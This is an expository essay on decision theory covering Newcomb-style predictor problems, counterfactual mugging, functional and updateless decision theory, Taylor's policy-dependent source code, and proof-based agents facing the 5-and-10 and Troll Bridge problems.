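# Policy-dependent source code and Omega's predictions: how an agent should evaluate policies it does not follow

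## Policies, programs and predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. In most versions, the agent should work out what would follow from each option and take the one with the best expected result. This is hard to apply when the agent is a deterministic program that has read its own code. Such a program returns only one answer in a given situation, so it will never take any of the other options. It still has to assess them to know which option is best.

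In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor (2020) proposed that the agent should suppose that, had it acted differently, it would have had different source code and would have seen that code when it looked. In the discussion of her post, she and Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the theory of rational agents, noted that learning one's source code is much like learning what a predictor has forecast. Philosophers have argued about such predictors since the 1960s, and puzzles about them provide most of the test cases for Taylor's proposal and its rivals.

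### Policies and the programs that implement them

An *action* is one of the things an agent can do at a moment of choice. An *observation history* is everything the agent has observed up to that moment. A *policy* is a function that assigns an action to every observation history the agent might have, including histories that never come about. *Source code* is the program that implements the policy. Here is a small example in the language Python, where `history[-1]` stands for the latest observation:

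```
def agent(history):
    if history[-1] == "box B is full": return "take box B only"
    return "take both boxes"
```

The policy here can be stated without code: take only box B after seeing it full, and take both boxes otherwise. Another programmer could produce the same behaviour with a lookup table, or by testing for the opposite condition, so many programs can implement one policy.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose that a single program implemented two different policies. Two functions differ only if they give different values somewhere, so for at least one history the first policy would prescribe box B alone, say, and the second policy both boxes. Now run the program on that history. It returns one answer, and that answer contradicts one of the two policies, so the program does not implement that policy after all. The argument assumes that the program halts and that it is deterministic.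 (If it uses random numbers, one can count those numbers among its observations, and the argument goes through as before.)

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observation histories. An agent with *k* available actions and *m* possible histories has *k* to the power *m* policies to choose from, so two actions and two histories give four policies.

### Three problems with a predictor

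Writers on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, call the predictor in such puzzles Omega. Omega forecasts an agent's action or policy and sets up the situation based on that forecast. Its forecasts are perfect unless the problem specifies a lower accuracy.

**Newcomb's problem**, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the oldest of the three. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. The predictor has since left.

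The agent sees the same thing whatever box B holds, so there are only two policies to compare. Agents who one-box find the million 99% of the time and average $990,000. Agents who two-box get $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, which averages $11,000. If the predictor errs equally often about both kinds of agent, one-boxers average more whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

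**The transparent form**, due to Gary Drescher, changes one thing: box B is transparent too, so the agent sees its contents before choosing. The predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. (Other versions tie the forecast to other observations.) Now there are two possible observations and hence four policies. With a 99% predictor, the method that Yudkowsky and Soares use gives these expected values:

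| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

In the first row, the predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.99, and the agent sees a full box and takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, and the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes for $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,000 plus $10, or $990,010. The choice at the full box accounts for nearly all of the difference between the rows. Yet an agent who sees a full box has $1,001,000 in front of it and gets $1,000 less than that by following the best policy.

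Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a stronger case of this conflict. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, so it had no chance to commit in advance. To rule out easy reasons for paying, Nesov specified that Omega is honest, that the agent will never meet it again, and that paying has no other effects.

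Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

- Paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

After the coin has landed tails, an agent that pays loses $100 for certain, and one that refuses loses nothing. The $10,000 that justified the policy of paying was available only if the coin landed heads. In the transparent boxes, by contrast, an agent with the better policy receives a million dollars. As in Newcomb's problem, Omega does not need to be very accurate. If its error rate is the same for payers and refusers, paying has the higher expected value before the toss whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

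### Two kinds of "if"

To compare options, an agent has to ask what happens *if* it takes each one, and English has two constructions for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates them with a well-worn pair of sentences:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first is an *indicative conditional*. Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept it, because if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. The second is a *counterfactual* (grammarians prefer "subjunctive conditional"). It is a much stronger claim, roughly that a second assassin was ready to kill Kennedy. If Oswald acted alone and nobody else planned to kill Kennedy, the first sentence is true and the second is false.

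The difference matters for choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. This inference is indicative. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 and nothing else had changed, she would have been poorer. An agent who used indicative reasoning to decide could conclude that it should take the $1 bill.

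### What four decision theories compare

Yudkowsky and Soares put the rival theories into a common form. An agent that has observed *x* gives each action *a* the score

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists agree on all of this except the arrow.

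In causal decision theory, the arrow is a counterfactual about the physical act. The agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are held fixed, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more however likely box B is to be full. The agent takes both boxes in the transparent version for the same reason. It refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging because paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads.

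**Evidential decision theory** interprets the arrow as conditional probability, P(*o* | *x*, *a*), so it evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so the agent one-boxes. In the other two problems, the agent has already conditioned on seeing a full box or on the coin having landed tails, so its action provides no further evidence about either. It therefore takes both boxes in one problem and refuses to pay in the other.

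Followers of either theory refuse Omega after the toss, but they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had described the mugging to them beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

**Functional decision theory** applies the counterfactual to the computation behind an act rather than to the act itself. The agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best result, and it imagines a change in everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, because nobody would imagine one of them giving a new answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other kept the old one. So when the agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this, and it one-boxes. It also one-boxes in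 the transparent form, even when it sees that box B is full. It uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, namely the output for the input "box B is full", and does not hold the observation fixed in the hypothetical case. If that output were "take both", the agent would probably be looking at an empty box. The same rule favours paying in the mugging, since the function's output for "tails" also determines Omega's forecast on heads.

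*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents an older, related theory that represents the decision-maker as a computation that others may share or predict, which is enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But a timeless agent handles observations differently, updating on them before it compares its options. Taylor therefore classes the theory as dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, while the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the theory's answer to that problem as apparently undefined.

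**Updateless decision theory** goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai wrote the mugging as a short program that contains the agent's code in two places: once where the agent decides whether to hand over $100, and once inside Omega's prediction routine. A single choice of output feeds into both places, and the agent picks the output that makes the whole program run best. In a later formulation, which McAllister (2011) sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses an entire policy at once. Before it looks at any input, it computes for every policy *f*

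EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the ways the world might unfold and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. It finds the policy with the highest score, and when an observation arrives it merely looks up what that policy prescribes. In the mugging it compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. In the two box problems it one-boxes, and in the transparent form it follows the first row of the table.

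On these three problems functional and updateless agents behave alike, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer a version of their theory that chooses among policies. Whether any of this behaviour is rational remains in dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the usual verdict that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most two-boxers leave with only $1,000 and nearly all one-boxers leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of defence that we should judge a way of deciding by how well the agents who use it do. The scores in the table support their side only if an agent who sees that the box is full has reason to consider them.

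### Scoring a policy that the program rules out

Each row of that table describes a different agent. Someone outside the problem can fill in all four rows by imagining four agents with different programs and asking how the predictor would treat each of them. This is harder for an agent inside the problem who has read its own code, because its program implements exactly one of the four policies and deliberation cannot change which one. An evidential agent that became certain of its action could not make the comparison, because conditioning on the alternative would mean conditioning on an event of probability zero. A functional agent has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it does not return, and an updateless agent needs a value of M(*f*, *E*) for policies that its code does not compute. One commenter on Taylor's post asked how to reason about the expected utility of choosing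 Y if they will in fact choose X and choosing Y is logically incoherent given their code. The same question applies to how an agent can score a policy that its own program rules out.

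## What would have to differ if the agent had acted otherwise

Taylor opens *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* with a thought experiment about a robot that learns about physics, discovers that it is a robot, and finds that its source code is a program labelled "A". It also believes it has free will, by which Taylor means only that an agent can, from its own perspective, choose one of several possible actions. The robot may take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before choosing, and A returns X.

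The robot is not surprised that it took X, but it remembers that Y seemed possible at the time. It wants its present beliefs to agree with its past ones, so it wants to believe that it could have taken Y. If it could have, there is some possible world with the same laws of physics in which it takes Y. In that world, A receives the same observations and returns Y. But A's output on those observations is the result of a fixed computation, and the robot has just run that computation and got X.

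A *logical counterfactual* is a supposed situation in which a fixed computation returns something other than its actual output. Most counterfactuals don't contradict logic in this way, such as supposing that a second assassin was waiting for Kennedy. Asking what A would return on some other input doesn't either, and programmers can answer that by reading the code or running it. The robot instead asks about a different output on the same input.

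### Why the supposed world is contradictory

Let *o* stand for the robot's observations up to the choice, including the sight of its own code. Taylor's argument then goes as follows:

1. A is deterministic and halts, so it returns exactly one action on *o*.
2. A returns X on *o*.
3. What a program returns on a given input is a matter of computation, so it is the same in every possible world.
4. X and Y are different actions.
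5. Suppose that in some possible world the robot has code A, observes *o* and takes Y.
6. The robot does whatever its code returns, so in that world A returns Y on *o*.
7. By 2 and 3, A also returns X on *o* in that world.
8. By 1, X and Y are then the same action, which contradicts 4.

A single contradiction makes the supposed world useless for choosing, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. By step 7, A returns X on *o* in the supposed world. So "either A returns X on *o*, or taking Y earns a million dollars" is also true there, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But A also returns Y in that world, and so does not return X. The second half must therefore be true, and the robot has proved that taking Y earns a million dollars. It can prove in the same way that taking Y earns nothing.

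An agent with little time to think may never reach the contradiction, since it must first work out what A returns. Taylor grants that one can reason about such a world for a while, but she objects that an agent that gains computing power must either give up the supposition or end up with a contradiction from which anything follows. A method for weighing options should improve, not break down, when the agent thinks harder.

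### Functional decision theory needs such suppositions

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the third premise. They write that if a decision function returns "cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" on that input. Their theory still requires an agent to consider what would happen if its function returned something else. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

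The gap appears when they try to write the theory down. They would like an operator called *true*, which takes a logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where that sentence holds. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture, another famous open problem about prime numbers, were false. With P for the agent's probabilities, *x* for its observations and V for the value of the outcome, the agent would choose the action *a* that maximises

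E(V | *true*(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*)).

Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define this operator, so they assume that the agent is given a graph G showing how the output of its decision function affects everything else. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the output to that action and recalculates everything downstream. This works in Newcomb's problem because they drew the graph themselves, with arrows from the function's output to both the act and the forecast. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

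They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent can also do without a general theory of the impossible, because it only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own function returned something else. People answer such questions fairly well.

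The comparison with mathematicians is of limited help to Taylor's robot, because mathematicians do not know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas the robot has run A and knows what it returns. Functional agents are often in nearly the same position. An agent clever enough to follow the theory can see in advance that it will one-box, but it must still work out what would happen if it two-boxed. The point about narrow questions is better, since people do foresee how others would have treated them had they chosen differently. But they may do so by imagining themselves as a different sort of person, which involves no impossible computation.

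Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant along those lines. An agent following it asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" It works out how well it would do with each function in a set and imitates the best one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, *d*. If the agent imagines running an alternative, *f*, while the predictor still studies *d*, the forecast no longer matches the action. To restore the match, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved like *f*, which again requires an impossible supposition.

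This objection assumes that the predictor would have studied *d* even if the agent had run *f*. But a predictor who inspects agents before filling the boxes would have found *f* in an agent that ran *f* and based the forecast on *f*. In this version, no computation has to give the wrong output, but something in the past has to be different.

### Giving up the laws or the past

Philosophers face a similar choice in debates about determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Cian Dorr asks readers to suppose that they had blinked one more time while reading his previous sentence. Under determinism, the actual distant past and the actual laws together entail that the extra blink did not occur. Anyone who supposes the blink must therefore change the past or the laws, or keep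 both and accept a contradiction. Yet it is natural to think that the distant past would have been exactly the same, and equally natural to think that the laws would still have been true.

David Lewis held that the laws would have been slightly different. In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), he considered what would have happened had he raised a hand that he in fact left on his desk. The past would have been the same until shortly before he raised it, when some small event that our laws forbid would have occurred, such as a few extra neurons firing. Lewis called this a small miracle because it violates the actual laws, though it does not violate the laws of the supposed world.

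Critics thought this gave ordinary people incredible powers. Lewis answered that he was able to do something such that, if he did it, some event would have broken a law. He was not able to break a law himself, because that event would have come before he raised his hand and he would not have caused it.

Applied to the robot, Lewis's view removes the contradiction at step 6. Just before the choice, a stray charge in a circuit makes the robot's body do Y. The program in its memory is still A, which still returns X on *o*, but the robot fails to do what the program prescribes.

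In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Dorr argues that if an agent had acted otherwise, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back. Lewis had doubted that such differences could be kept small, since nothing guarantees that they shrink further into the past. If they didn't, counterfactuals would be very hard to assess, because we rely on many historical facts when we judge them. Dorr answers that the differences would usually have been tiny and would have become noticeable only just before the event. A few particles could have been in other places centuries ago without any visible effect until the extra blink. The robot's stray charge could have arisen in the same way, without breaking any law.

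### Betting on the past and on the laws

Whether one gives up the laws or the past may seem to matter only to metaphysicians. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed that it also affects which action an agent should take. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent called Suzie has to choose between two bets on a proposition P. She believes that she is free to take either bet, and also that at every past time there was already a cause that determined which one she would take. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, determines that she takes Bet 2. Suppose that the bets pay as follows:

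| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie cannot causally affect the distant past, so a causal decision theorist holds the truth of P fixed. Bet 1 is then $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. If *p* is Suzie's probability for P, the expected value is 11*p* − 1 dollars for Bet 1 and 11*p* − 10 dollars for Bet 2.

But two of the four cells are impossible. If Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past determined her to do so, P is false, and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is therefore false. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, gives a version without bets, in which someone likes raising her hand but would much prefer that the world 10,000 years ago had determined her to lower it.

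Lewis's and Dorr's accounts lead to different advice for Suzie. Suppose she will in fact take Bet 1. On Lewis's account, if she had taken Bet 2, a small miracle would have occurred and the distant past would have been the same, so P would still have been false and she would have lost $10. On Dorr's account, the past would have been slightly different, so P would have been true and she would have won $1.

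A second bet, on the laws themselves, causes trouble for Lewis in another way. In the version that Adam Elga gives in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature. You think D more likely than not. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you are certain that your choice has no causal influence on whether D is true. If you want to endorse truths and deny falsehoods, you should obviously raise your hand. Small miracles lead to the opposite advice, as one can see by checking in each situation whether you would have been right:

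| Actual situation | If you raise your hand | If you keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and you will raise your hand | right | right, because a miracle would have made D false |
| D is true and you will keep it down | wrong, because a miracle would have made D false | wrong |
| D is false | wrong | right |

The two options tie whenever D is true. When D is false, keeping your hand down is better, assuming that D would have been false whatever you did. Schwarz argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that this assumption should hold in nearly all such cases. So an agent who is 99% confident of D should still keep its hand down, denying D, because the options differ only if D is false. As Schwarz points out, the agent then signals something it is confident is false.

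In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara traces these cases to the counterfactuals in the classic formulation of causal decision theory. If a different choice would have meant different laws or a different past, an opponent can offer bets that depend on either change. Holding the laws fixed gives the sensible answer to Elga's question about D. But McNamara argues that no theory that scores options by supposing the agent takes them can both endorse D in his first case and take two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Causal decision theorists want to do both, so holding the laws fixed is a bigger problem for them than for someone who already favours one-boxing.

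Other philosophers have tried to hold both the laws and the past fixed. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* contains two proposals. The first adds impossible worlds to Lewis's semantics, so that an agent can suppose a different choice without supposing different laws. The second changes how we describe the troublesome bets. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow outlines a semantics on which a different choice would have involved no violation of the laws and, as a separate conditional, no difference in the initial conditions of the universe. Under determinism, no consistent world contains the different choice together with the same laws and initial conditions, so no complete and consistent description of what would have happened can support both of Gallow's conditionals. The appeal to impossible worlds openly gives up logical consistency, and it must explain,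 as functional decision theory must, which consequences an agent may draw inside a contradictory supposition.

Taylor's answer is that a robot that took Y would have had a different program, B. This involves no contradiction, since A still returns X and B returns Y, but it usually requires a different past. In the discussion of her post, Taylor said that a robot that finds it has code B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and hence that something was different in how they came to write it. She said the difference might ultimately be in the initial conditions, random events, laws, or *indexical* facts, meaning facts about who and where one is. She could include random events because only the robot's program has to be deterministic. If the programmers tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the robot could have had B without a miracle or any change to the world before the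 toss.

Taylor's changes are larger and earlier than Dorr's. On Dorr's account, typical differences stay tiny until shortly before the choice, so a robot that took Y could have read the same code that morning. Taylor's robot would have read different code. In Newcomb's problem, this difference can determine whether the robot should take both boxes. Suppose a predictor inspects the robot's program a week before the choice. With a miracle at the last minute, or a past that differs only microscopically until then, the predictor still finds A and the contents of box B stay the same, so taking both boxes gains $1,000. If the robot would have had another program all along, the predictor would have read that program and filled the boxes accordingly. All of these suppositions are consistent, so consistency alone does not settle which one an agent should use.

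### Can the contradiction be kept out?

Some readers of Taylor's post denied that there was any contradiction to avoid. One commenter argued that the world where A returns Y is inconsistent only with what actually happened. In the commenter's view, problems arise when people mix the hypothesis with their picture of reality, and they avoid this by considering hypotheses in a "sandbox", separate from what they know.

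Taylor replied that the contradiction arises within the hypothesis itself. Anyone who supposes that the robot has code A can deduce, without observing the robot, that A returns X, which contradicts the supposition that A returns Y. The commenter answered that she was assuming determinism, perfect knowledge of one's own code, and an obligation to consider hypotheses in full detail, which are very strong conditions. Taylor said that logical counterfactuals are best motivated under these conditions, because without determinism or known source code there is no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds.

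The hypothesis that the robot takes Y is consistent if it leaves out the robot's code, and people make most of their decisions with hypotheses of this kind. But if the hypothesis includes the full text of the code, A, isolating it in a sandbox does not prevent a contradiction. To avoid one, the sandbox has to leave out the code, the rules for running it, or the assumption that the robot obeys it, and someone has to choose which.

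Another commenter defended a different method, which is to remove the conflicting facts before reasoning begins. If a vase is broken and we ask what would have happened had it stayed whole, we should first delete the fact that it is broken, along with anything that implies it. Pearl's *causal models* do this systematically. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each one depends on others. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, illustrates the method with Pearl's example of a firing squad:

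- The captain signals if and only if the court orders an execution.
- Each of two shooters fires if and only if the captain signals.
- The prisoner dies if and only if at least one shooter fires.

Suppose the court gave no order, so nobody fired and the prisoner lived. What if the first shooter had fired? Adding "the first shooter fires" to the model produces a contradiction, since the equations imply that he does not. Pearl replaces the equation for the first shooter with the statement that he fires. The court and the captain stay as they were, the second shooter holds his fire, and the prisoner dies. Vandenburgh observes that this breaks the model's causal laws, and prefers to keep the equations and change the starting values. The first shooter then fires only if the court orders the execution, in which case the captain signals and both shooters fire. So the choice between breaking the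 laws and changing the past comes up again in a model with five variables.

The answer also depends on which variables the model contains. If Vandenburgh adds a variable for the possibility, however unlikely, that the first shooter decides to fire without a signal, then the shooter's firing no longer implies that the captain signalled.

Deletion works for the firing squad because each dependence is a separate equation that can be deleted. The fact that A returns X is harder to delete because it follows from the text of A and the rules of computation. A robot that deletes only that fact can derive it again. The robot could instead delete the link between its program and its body, as Lewis's miracle does, or the fact that it runs A. Or it could treat A's output as a variable to set at will, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but this avoids the contradiction only as long as the graph leaves out the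 steps by which A computes that output. The commenter who recommended deletion acknowledged that there are often many possible edits and that they can lead to different results. He saw this as freedom of design, but an agent choosing between one box and two still needs a reason to prefer one edit to another.

Another commenter, who also drew on Pearl, proposed that in the world where the robot takes Y, its code is A′, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that the basic idea seemed sound and described it as the way of carrying out her own proposal that changes the source code least.

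## Reasoning from what one's own action implies

Before she turned to policy-dependent source code, Taylor held a view she calls *counterfactual nonrealism*. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. There are only the sequences of actions the agent takes and observations it gets. Several actions seem possible to the agent because it does not yet know which one it will take.

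Such an agent can still compare its options by using *material conditionals* to work out what follows from each. The material conditional "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. A robot that has not yet worked out what its program returns can prove "if I take Y, I get $10" from the rules of its situation, without describing a world in which the program returns Y. As Taylor acknowledges, one of the possibilities the robot is considering is contradictory, but it may be unable to tell which one before it acts.

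### Choosing by proof

*Proof-based updateless decision theory* makes this idea exact. Vladimir Slepnev developed a model of it with Vladimir Nesov and published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a program, W, that returns a payoff. The agent is a program, A, that runs inside W and has the text of both. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also prove facts about programs. For each action *a*, the agent looks for a payoff *u* such that PA proves

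A() = *a* → W() = *u*.

It then takes the action with the highest *u*. In Taylor's description, the agent looks for proofs that an action yields *at least* a certain amount and takes the action with the highest guaranteed amount. Slepnev also gives the agent an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given statement, so the agent never searches forever.

Newcomb's problem takes three lines in this form:

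```
def W():
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == "one box" else 0
    return box_b if A() == "one box" else box_b + 1000
```

The predictor and the agent both use the value of A(). If that value is "one box", box B holds the million and W returns it. If it is "two boxes", box B is empty and W returns $1,000. Both conditionals follow from the text of W alone, so the agent can prove them without knowing anything about its own workings. If it acts on these proofs, it takes one box.

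### The 5-and-10 problem

The agent may find other proofs first. Suppose it may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows line by line how a proof-based agent can end up with the $5.

The argument relies on *Löb's theorem*. For any statement φ, if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", then PA proves φ. So PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for statements that it proves anyway, even though the implication means only that a PA proof of φ can be trusted.

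The proof uses a self-referential sentence G that is equivalent to "if PA proves G, then φ". Suppose PA proves G. Then PA also proves that it proves G, because checking a proof is mechanical. So PA proves φ, and by the theorem's assumption φ is then true. Thus if PA proves G, then φ, which is equivalent to G. This whole argument works inside PA, so PA proves G, and hence φ.

Now suppose that for each bill, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove. For the $5 bill it tries $5 first, and for the $10 bill it tries $0 first. The agent knows this order because it has read its own code.

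1. The text of W yields a proof that if the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets $5. The agent finds this proof and records $5.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill.
3. The agent takes only one bill, so PA also proves that it does not take the $10 bill.
4. A material conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so PA proves "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0".
5. The agent tries $0 first for the $10 bill, so it finds this proof, records $0 and stops looking.
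6. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5 bill.
7. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill, it does take it. This follows from the text of the two programs, so PA proves it.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill.

PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, so the agent does take the $5 bill. It has made no logical mistake. The statement "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10 bill. Such conditionals are called *spurious counterfactuals*. PA also proves that taking the $10 bill yields $10, but the agent stopped before it got to that payoff.

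Benson-Tilsen points out that the derivation works only for some search orders. The agent must be able to prove that it will find the $0 proof before any other proof about the $10 bill. If the same steps worked for every order, they would also show that the agent takes the $10 bill, and PA would be inconsistent.

Real agents have no oracle, but this alone does not protect them from arguments of this type. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

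### The chicken rule

Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev built into his model. Before the agent looks for any payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it will *not* take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. This is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*.

If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out this threat. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10 bill, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof for step 4 above to use. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose PA proved that one-boxing yields $42. PA also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it would prove that the agent does not one-box. The agent would then one-box because of that proof, which again contradicts PA's soundness.

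Another remedy is to change the order of the search. In *A different angle on UDT*, the agent goes through the possible outcomes in order and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it starts with the best outcome, it looks for an action that yields $10 before it considers anything worse, and takes the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen found that this remedy and the chicken rule are closely related. He studied simple agents that know their search order but don't know in advance which payoff belongs to which action. The only search order that guarantees such an agent the best result is one that starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. With that order, a proof that the agent will not take an action would make the action look as good as possible, which would give the agent a reason to take it.

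Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with the chicken rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule, and the rule is harder to apply when the agent reasons with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework he considered, this may only ensure that the action has an infinitesimal probability.

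### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski describes a more serious difficulty in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent considers every payoff it can prove for each action and chooses the action with the highest one. This agent has no trouble with the 5-and-10 problem. But it can reason about the bridge as follows:

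1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. By its own rule, it does so only if PA also proves a better payoff for crossing.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and hence that the agent does not cross. But PA can also verify that the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
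5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He does not object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

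In a second version, the decision itself seems wrong. The agent now assigns probabilities, giving zero to anything it can refute, and normally takes the action with the highest expected value. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if crossing has probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it would never cross to maximize expected value. So if it does cross, the chicken rule must be responsible, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, because it never weighs the risk.

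Letting the agent experiment does not solve the problem if the troll also punishes crossings made at random. Demski says, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent might cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument and stops.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, at least in the first version. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. Suppose moving your queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. He argued that it would be a mistake to reject the move on the grounds that only poor players put their queens in danger and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. A player has to work out the consequences of a move before calling it foolish. The analogy is stronger for the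 second version, where the agent has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

Demski calls the result a catch-22 because spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, come back without the chicken rule, but an agent that uses the rule can reason itself out of crossing a safe bridge. Taylor accepted that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that play chicken, and said that counterfactual nonrealism probably needs such approaches.

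### Conditional probability instead of material conditionals

Demski thought that a nonrealist should give up material conditionals and use conditional beliefs, as evidential decision theorists do. The standard definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

This does not help on the bridge. If the agent has proved "if A then B", it gives "A and not B" probability zero, so P(B | A) is 1 whenever A has nonzero probability. An agent that has proved that crossing yields −10 therefore expects −10 from crossing. If A has probability zero, as when the agent is certain that it won't take the $10 bill, P(B | A) is undefined.

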